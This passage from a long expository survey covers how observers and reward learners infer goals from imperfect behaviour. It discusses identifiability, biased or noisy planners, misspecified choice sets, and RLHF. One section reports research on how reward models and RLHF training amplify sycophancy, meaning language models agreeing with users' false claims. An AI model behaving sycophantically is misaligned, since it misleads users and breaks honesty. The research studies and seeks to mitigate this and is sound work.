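The case is stronger for the reversed pair, because a program that looks for the smallest number is about as long as one that looks for the largest. Any preference between R and −R therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

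The degenerate pairs also differ in how much harm they would do if a helper believed them. A helper who believes in (p_g, R_π) will help the woman do what she already does, including her mistakes. One who believes that she wants nothing has no reason to do anything in particular. One who believes in the reversed pair will work against her. This choice rarely arises in real algorithms, because they search a short list of planners that excludes the perverse ones. The usual problem is that the list also omits the right planner.

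Excluding the three degenerate pairs individually would not solve the problem, because an observer could combine them. For example, the observer could suppose that on weekdays the woman wants nothing, and that at weekends she wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to supply *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot provide these. They compare this to David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be cannot be derived from statements about what is. Since people often agree about who is being irrational, they presumably share such assumptions. The observer needs normative assumptions even if the conjecture is false, because a preference for simple explanations is itself an assumption the observer supplies.

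The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the same difficulty. Even with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows a general way to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. More accurate predictions don't help, because a perfect model of the person also reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of mistakes that it can use to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which reward functions remain possible under several standard models of behaviour, and similarly concludes that it will never be realistic to remove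 the ambiguity completely outside very narrow domains.

### Learning a person's biases from known goals

If an observer knows what someone wants in some tasks, the person's errors in those tasks may reveal how they plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using twelve simulated actors in grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Six actors chose without noise: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated the chance of its moves succeeding, one that underestimated it, one that gave in to temptation and one that planned around it. The other six were the same actors with Boltzmann noise added.

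Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model the actor's planning. In one method, they trained it on 7,000 grids with known rewards to predict the actor's actions from the rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids. This assumes that the actor plans the same way in all of them. A second method used no known rewards and assumed that the actor was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal actor, then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together. For comparison, they also trained networks on a fixed assumption about the actor, and tried an exact planning calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour.

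The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Actors without noise | Actors with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann actor | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
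| Network, assumes an optimal actor | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal actor | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network, learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner from known rewards scored about ten percentage points higher on average than assuming a Boltzmann actor. But for the six actors without noise, five of which had a systematic bias, the method did no better than a network that ignored bias, and an exact planner that ignored bias did better than both. Among the noisy actors, most of the gain over the Boltzmann assumption came from the two that dealt with temptation, and the learned planner did worse than that assumption for an overconfident actor.

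Shah and colleagues say the neural network's inaccuracy "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. They base this on the optimal actor, for which the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact planner did far worse for noisy actors, so the comparison depends on the actor. None of the actors were people, who may well have different biases in different tasks.

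The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. A flexible planner that starts with no assumption about rationality can fit the behaviour with almost any reward function, so the rewards it finds are nearly useless. Known rewards solve this problem only because someone has supplied them. In an experiment with people, the researcher would have to assume that participants want to reach the goal they are given, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they measured β on a practice goal.

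### Choosing well when several rewards fit

Most algorithms that learn rewards pick one reward function that fits and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit and choosing the answer whose worst possible error is smallest:

x* = the x that minimises the maximum of L(r, x) over every r that fits

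where L(r, x) is the loss from giving the answer x if r is the true reward function. When the question is how much someone prefers one way of behaving to another, the method finds the largest and smallest preference that fit and answers with the midpoint.

In one example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball on the road at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but the six demonstrations and comparisons it is given are consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. It therefore estimates 0.20, the midpoint, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Arbitrarily choosing one of the reward functions that fit the evidence could give an error of up to 1.64.

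The range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which way of steering Alice prefers. Using the midpoint reduces the harm from not knowing this, but doesn't identify what she wants. The method also requires the observer to state how each piece of evidence limits the reward function, for instance that a demonstration is within a certain distance of optimal. With no assumption about the planner, every reward function fits the evidence, and the midpoint is always zero.

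Limits on the size of rewards matter too. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a case in which an observer sees an expert choose in one environment and has to choose for the expert in another. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, each option in the new environment could be arbitrarily bad, so preparing for the worst case doesn't help the observer choose.

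### Comparing people and changing the situation

Further evidence can do more than a cautious choice if the observer accepts the assumption it depends on. Harold Kelley, who described the discounting principle, also proposed in 1967 that people attribute an effect to whatever varies along with it. In his account, they consider whether other people do the same thing, whether this person does it in other situations, and whether the person does it repeatedly.

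If everyone goes round the woman's street, and she walks straight down other streets, the cause is probably something about the street. If only she goes round, and she does the same on every street, it is probably something about her. Noise would make her route vary from day to day. An errand produces a mixed pattern, since only she takes the detour and only on this street, but she takes it every morning. The psychologist Bertram Malle objected that such comparisons don't distinguish what people do for a reason from what they do unintentionally. A woman who loves long walks and one who turns left out of habit could produce the same pattern.

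After three detours in the running example, the probability that a wall caused them is 0.58. To show how much these comparisons can add, the table gives the new probability after one more walk, for four kinds of walk.

| Next walk | She or the stranger detours | She or the stranger goes direct | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same woman, with nothing changed | 0.63 | 0 | 0.09 bits |
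| An unrelated stranger | 0.95 | 0 | 0.79 bits |
| The woman, once the street is certainly clear | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.47 bits |
| The woman, once her suspected errand has moved to the direct route | 0.98 | 0 | 0.88 bits |

The last column shows how much each walk would, on average, reduce the observer's uncertainty about the wall. The observer starts with 0.98 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Seeing the same detour on a fourth morning would remove almost none of that uncertainty, while watching one stranger would remove most of it. On a clear street, a random walker takes the detour only 8% of the time, so seeing a stranger take it multiplies the odds of a wall by more than twelve.

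The calculation for the stranger assumes that a wall would stop everyone and that the two walkers have independent errands and beliefs. Suppose, as before, that 5% of walkers wrongly believe the street is closed. The probability of a wall after three detours is then 0.38, and the stranger's detour raises it to 0.82. But if both walkers have read the same mistaken notice, the stranger's detour doesn't help distinguish the false belief from a wall.

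Clearing the street works as a test only if the woman knows that it is clear and has not formed a habit of taking the detour. Moving the errand is the most informative test in the table, but the observer has to guess the errand correctly. If the observer moves the bakery but she was going to the chemist, she will keep taking the detour, and the observer will become 98% sure that there is a wall even though there may not be one.

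### How long the choice takes

Someone who always picks the same option reveals that it is better but not by how much. The time the choice takes can fill this gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other. If r is the difference in value between options A and B, and a is the height of the barriers, then

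P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × r))

average time = a × tanh(a × r) / r

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. The first line is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2a, so in this model people are unreliable because they decide on too little evidence.

With a = 1, someone picks A 99.75% of the time if it is better by 3 units and 99.97% of the time if it is better by 4. An observer would need thousands of choices to notice the difference. The average decision time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25, which is much easier to detect. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for strong preferences, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error grows far more slowly when response times are added. Their experimental results on synthetic and partly synthetic data were consistent with this.

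The method assumes that the observer knows a and how long the person takes to read and understand the options. If a is unknown, the method recovers only r/a, and a strong preference again looks like a hasty decision. In the walking example, if low β comes from low barriers, the very noisy walker decides about fifty times as fast as the ordinary one, though both find the detour 4 units worse. The walker with an errand takes one and a half times as long as the ordinary one. A woman who knows that a wall blocks the street has nothing to decide and may not pause at all, so a quick turn at the corner could mean either carelessness or a wall.

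Other work relaxes some of these requirements. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach beyond the drift-diffusion model, but requires the observer's candidate functions to include the true ratio of the average decision to the average time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a learner given only choices cannot adapt to every new person's rewards, and that response times remove this obstacle. But its model assumes that everyone has the same barriers, and so is equally cautious.

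People also use timing. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people judge the strength of someone's preference by how fast that person decides, even when bargaining. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) asked participants to infer a player's goal in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Participants relied mostly on the player's moves, but timing and whether a goal was achievable sometimes influenced them too, especially when the moves were uninformative.

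### Asking, and choosing what to ask

An observer who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to a robot that learns to carry a mug of coffee. A person guides the robot arm and keeps the mug well away from a laptop, but sometimes moves it close to a bystander. The person guiding the arm may not mind how close the mug comes to the bystander, or may have been too busy watching the laptop.

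The robot first estimates from the demonstrations how much each feature matters. It keeps the estimates for features that the person handled consistently, discards those for features that seem neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple, don't matter. It then shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It chooses the pair with the highest expected information, the measure used in the table of walks above. Since it is uncertain mainly about the neglected features, it tends to pick paths that differ in them.

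In simulations, this recovered 13.0% more reward than a standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 setups. In the best case, it recovered 30.8% more after four questions. Twelve people then answered questions about simulated paths. The revised starting estimate significantly improved what the robot learned, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. However, the researchers gave the participants their goals and told the algorithm which feature was unclear. With real demonstrations, the algorithm would have to identify that feature itself and could get it wrong.

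The instruction to focus on one feature also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature. The algorithm assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann formula and, when told to focus on one feature, consider only that feature. If someone also takes the laptop into account, the algorithm will draw the wrong inference from the answer.

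The observer could ask the woman why she took the detour. An answer such as "The street is blocked" or "I was posting a letter" would distinguish between explanations that fit her route equally well. But what she says is also behaviour, so it is part of π, and in principle the same theorem applies to it. To use her answer, the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows her own reasons. Carruthers argues that people readily invent reasons for their own habits, which gives reason to doubt the second assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that even the order of questions can change what people say they value.

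### Looking inside the actor

Evidence about how an agent makes decisions can help distinguish explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and that she calls his bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may want to please him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he must hold the only hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, an observer could tell them apart by reading the code. A program designed to win would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while one designed to lose would estimate that chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below half.

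This works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and a brain has no labels. Researchers who study AI systems face a similar difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts researchers who attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour with those who look for goals by measuring its internal states. The second approach assumes each goal corresponds to a distinct internal state that researchers can find.

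## What a reward learner gets wrong when it picks the wrong explanation

A reward learner is an algorithm that infers what people want from what they do. Few reward learners weigh hidden constraints, hidden goals and noise against each other as explanations for inefficient actions. Designers usually choose one model of the person beforehand, and anything that model leaves out can distort the inferred reward. One of the three causes can be mistaken for another in six ways, which the table illustrates with invented cases.

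| True cause | Inferred cause | Everyday case | Unhelpful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Goal | A student buys the cheapest food because she has little money | A shopping app concludes that she likes it and still recommends it after she finds a job |
| Constraint | Noise | A man types slowly because he has a broken wrist | His manager thinks he is careless and sends him on a typing course |
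| Goal | Constraint | A woman takes the stairs for exercise | The caretaker thinks the lift is broken and calls an engineer |
| Goal | Noise | A driver chooses the scenic coast road | The satnav treats this as a wrong turn and directs him back to the motorway |
| Noise | Constraint | A cyclist misses a turning | A mapping service marks the turning as closed and sends other cyclists the long way |
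| Noise | Goal | A shopper taps the wrong brand of coffee | The shop adds that brand to her weekly order |

Some of these errors are discovered quickly, since the engineer will find that the lift works. The shopping app's error can last for years, because the student keeps buying cheap food, as the app predicts. The predictions fail only when she has more money, which is also when better recommendations would help her.

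### Options the person never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. A cheaper packet on the shelf has more peanuts, but it looks dull and she doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

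Suppose the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to value the flashy packet 2 units more than the cheap one or 2 units less, and takes her β to be 1. If it assumes that she saw both packets, one purchase of the flashy packet raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 88%, and five purchases raise it above 99.99%. If it knows that she saw only the flashy one, the probability stays at 50% however often she buys it.

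Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. The researchers compared how well the robot performed with the person's real list of options and with a wrong one. The table gives the average loss from using the wrong list, over 24 trials per row. Reaching the goal was worth 2 units, and a negative loss means that the robot did better with the wrong list.

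| Could the person choose the best path? | Robot's list of options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The peanuts and the hidden wall both belong in the fourth row because the robot's list includes a better option that the person didn't have. The last row is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list.

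Suppose a wall leaves the woman walking to work only a 9-minute and a 12-minute route, and she takes the 9-minute one. An observer is deciding whether each minute of walking has a reward of −1 or +1 for her. If the observer knows these are her only two routes, the odds are 20 to 1 that she dislikes walking. If the observer wrongly adds a 5-minute and a 7-minute route, the odds become 3 to 1 that she enjoys it. If the observer also leaves out the 12-minute route, her route seems to be the longest available, and the odds that she enjoys walking rise to 55 to 1.

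Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list of options to make the worst case less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the list is already too long. A robot can at least recognise its mistake when someone chooses an option that isn't on its list, and the researchers recommend that it then fall back on a safe default.

The small losses in the first two rows cancel exactly, as Freedman and colleagues prove they must. If a person would choose the same option from either of two lists, mistaking the first list for the second does exactly as much harm as the reverse mistake does good, so the expected loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely. In practice, the two mistakes are unlikely to be equally common, because observers probably overlook other people's constraints more often than they imagine constraints that don't exist.

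A fifth grid used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the square called the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. As a result, it drew badly wrong conclusions about what the person wanted, and its performance fell by 0.67 units.

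### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm from assuming that a person with a systematic bias makes only random errors. They describe biases as changes to the *Bellman update*, a standard calculation for finding the best plan:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The value V of a state s is the value of the best action a available there. To value an action, the update takes each state s′ that might come next, adds the immediate reward r to γ times the value of s′, weights the total by the probability P of reaching s′, and sums the results. The discount rate γ is close to 1 for someone who cares almost as much about the future as about the present. Repeating the update until the values stop changing gives the perfect planner's values. Changing any part of the update models a person who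 plans badly in a particular way.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Replaced by a Boltzmann-weighted average | Noisy |
| Probabilities | Made more or less certain | Overestimates or underestimates their control over events |
| Probabilities | Shifted towards good or bad outcomes | Optimistic or pessimistic |
| Reward | Large amounts compressed, losses weighted differently from gains | Averse to losses, for example |
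| Sum of present and future | Replaced by a rule that favours the larger of the two | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Steeper, cut off after a few steps, or hyperbolic | Short-sighted or easily tempted |

The study simulated people with each bias, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. It used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions per state. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs with exact Bayesian calculations, so that calculation errors couldn't be confused with errors in the model of the person.

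Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function. Before watching anyone, the learner gives each candidate a probability of 1/64, so its loss is 4.16. Watching someone can make the loss worse. If the learner becomes confident in the wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss rises to 6.9.

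This happened when the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational. Its inferences could be worse than the ones it started with, and using the wrong model mattered much more than which bias the person had. For example, in a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, a person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't see the larger reward and goes to the smaller one. As in the example of the peanuts in dull packaging, a learner using a Boltzmann model assumes that the person compared the two options, so it infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

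The learner could avoid most of this harm with an imperfect model. In many cases, it did much better than with the Boltzmann model if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better than with the Boltzmann model when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, for example by assuming that the person discounted the future steeply when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

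Chan and colleagues fixed the Boltzmann model's β at 10, which makes the learner treat most choices as deliberate. A lower β might have limited its losses, although Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β doesn't help with every bias.

### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect planning

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner had the correct model, every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more than perfect planning did. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 steps, moderate optimists were the most informative. Other settings revealed less, especially extreme ones, so the result doesn't mean that bias is informative in general.

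A perfect planner may do the same thing whatever it wants. In the researchers' driving example, a driver wants to move into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed. Simulated drivers gave speed one of four weights and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Those who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the two cars, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty about the weight. Of those who planned three or five steps ahead, the drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, and the rest merged. Watching them removed 50% of the uncertainty at three steps and 41% at five.

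The learner was given how far ahead each driver planned. If it had assumed that the drivers planned perfectly, it might have had to attribute the overtaking to a preference for driving off the road.

Noise can be informative in the same way. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 2 units. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, so their choices never show whether it is worth 1 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2. Chan and colleagues prove that the advantage of learning from noisy choices can be arbitrarily large. But the observer must already know β, because behaviour alone can't separate it from reward.

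### Do small errors in the model matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in a model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong.

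Suppose a woman sets her thermostat to exactly 20.13 degrees. The observer's model of her is correct except that it leaves out one quirk. If she loved the cold, she would be oddly attached to that exact number. The quirk barely changes her overall behaviour, because it affects such a narrow range of temperatures. But it makes a love of the cold by far the best explanation of this setting, and the observer, not knowing about it, will instead conclude that she likes a mild room. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect precisely the actions the observer happened to see.

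They then prove a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. If the condition holds for both the real person and the model, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition often seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

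The limit can also be too loose to be useful. They show, for instance, that if the observer has the person's discount rate slightly wrong, the error in the model, measured as a divergence, is at most proportional to the difference between the assumed and true rates. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula gives a maximum divergence of 200. The divergence is only 0.69 when someone always takes one option and the model predicts a coin toss.

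Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the reward grew steadily with the error in the model, without jumps. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The observer's estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into its model.

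This test was easy because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad and each new version of the model included more of the correct answer. A researcher who revises a model of people by guesswork can't be sure that each change makes it more accurate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare two reward functions by their numerical values, which depend partly on an arbitrary scale. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001, for instance, are numerically close but imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving. Their distance measure is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

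By this measure, getting β wrong does no harm if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows exactly how often they take each action, because the error then changes only the scale of the rewards. The harm described earlier, mistaking a slip for an errand, arises when the observer has seen only a few choices.

A wrong discount rate is far more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer using the standard models has the discount rate even slightly wrong, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward it infers and the true one. The same holds if it is even slightly wrong about what each action leads to.

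Some rewards cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a reward function gives a woman 980 units for entering a café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. At a discount rate of 0.98, the later loss counts as 980, so the visit is worth nothing and doesn't affect her behaviour. An observer who assumes this rate can't tell whether her reward function includes these two amounts. If her true rate is 0.99, the loss counts as 990 and the visit is worth −10. A helper who wrongly includes the two amounts and plans at her true rate will steer her away from a café she doesn't mind. Larger amounts would cause the same error if the two rates were closer together.

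A reward function that adds 980 units for entering a café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it is implausible. The theorem is about the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions might avoid it, but the observer would have to be sure of not ruling out the true one. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only one reward function fits best. The reward in their experiments had a single unknown number, so the learner could not infer amounts that cancel out.

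The two results are therefore compatible, and how much a small error in the model matters depends on how much freedom the learner has. With a nearly correct model, a learner that estimates a few sensible features should usually make only small errors, but one that may give any reward to any event can make large ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that, for the standard models, ambiguity about the reward does no harm as long as the observer uses the learned reward only in the environment where they learned it. It can do harm when someone uses the reward elsewhere, which is usually why they learned a reward instead of copying the behaviour.

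### How raters' biases reach language models

Language model developers learn rewards on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called raters read two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each response a score r, so that the Boltzmann formula predicts the raters' choices from the scores. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

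Collecting more ratings averages out raters' random mistakes, but if raters share a bias, it only makes the reward model more confident that the bias reflects what people want. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that working conditions can create a shared bias even when raters never influence each other. For example, if tired raters skim long answers and mark them down, the reward model will learn that people want short ones.

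Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, may arise when a reward model is trained on agreeable answers without the rater's reasons for preferring them. The rater may want the user to feel supported, without wanting the answer to be false. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and be trying to pick the accurate answer. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, and the reward model gives agreement a higher score.

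Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a score. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each response becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(t × r)

where t is the strength of the training. (They call it β, but it describes the training and not the raters.) Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing scores one unit higher than correcting the user. The rate of agreement rises to 40% at t = 1 and 83% at t = 3. If correcting scored one unit higher, the rate would fall to 8% at t = 1. A model that never agreed with the claim would have no agreeable responses for training to make more common.

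Agreement scores higher than correction if raters prefer it on average, but the average is over log-odds, so the size of each majority matters as well as how often agreement wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeable response in nine comparisons out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are then slightly negative, so correction scores higher even though agreement won nine times.

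Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

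The experiment supports the researchers' account of how training amplifies a biased score. It provides less evidence about where the bias came from, because they tested finished reward models without tracing the scores back to particular raters. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined ratings in three large public datasets. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore don't reward flattery in every case, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues finding no preference for agreement on most prompts.

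A learner could still draw the wrong lesson from such ratings. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI system whose whole model of its raters is one number, the probability that they reward agreement. If feedback often favours agreement over accuracy, the system settles on a high probability and agrees with everyone. One number can't represent raters who want agreement when they are right and correction when they are wrong.

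Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one unit would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that their penalty prevents an increase in agreement with the smallest possible change to the training, but they haven't tried it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

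### Varying β from one comparison to the next

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to limit the damage while the reward model is learning. Most developers use one β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have another language model act as a judge and estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a known bias. They then set

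β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence.

One example is a famous puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge looks at the answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high β.

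Changing β for all comparisons wouldn't help. If three raters in four choose the biased answer, any fixed β above 0 gives that answer the higher score, and lowering β widens the gap. If each choice has its own β, the correct answer scores higher when the β for choosing it is more than three times the β for choosing the biased one.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer at least as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on those choices, and then used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model answered correctly. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

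| Biased choices for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, the other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as a β of 1. Varying β also worked on a second language model, raising its accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%. It barely changed the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness. On a smaller set of questions, varying β again did far better than a fixed β, but with only 21 test questions, its advantage over the untrained model could have been due to chance.

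Most of the improvement comes from the judge. For the 21 biases that it identified more than 85% of the time, varying β improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers also checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed its scores where they tended to point the wrong way. The method still describes a biased choice as a noisy one, which works here because the judge supplies outside information about which choices to distrust. That information is an example of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide.

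The simulated raters also had an advantage over real ones because every question had an answer the researchers could treat as correct. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only where long-running psychological research shows that people reason badly. They assume that a rater has a true preference that the bias hides. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on preferences that people form only when asked about them. If a rater had no view about two poems until asked to compare them, there is no earlier preference for the judge to recover.

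## How language models explain people's odd choices

Suppose a woman asks a travel assistant built on a language model to book her a flight. Her history shows three trips on which she changed planes, although a direct flight cost only a little more each time. The assistant may conclude that she likes to break up her journeys, and offer her connections from then on. It has then inferred a goal from inefficient actions without being given a value of β or a list of possible explanations. Its assumptions about people come from its training, so researchers have to measure them by giving models choices to predict or explain and comparing the answers with people's.

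### Predicting what people choose

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. At least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. A player who cares only about average winnings takes the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. For example, a 50% chance of $22 has an expected value of $11, so this player prefers it to a certain $10, though many people would take the $10.

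The table shows how strongly the models' predictions correlated with the option that had the higher expected value and with what people chose. Each model answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

| Model | Expected value, at once | Expected value, after reasoning | People's choices, at once | People's choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
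| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. The reported errors imply that most people chose the better gamble in about 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted that they would in about 97%. In the Boltzmann formula, its predictions correspond to a very high β for nearly everyone.

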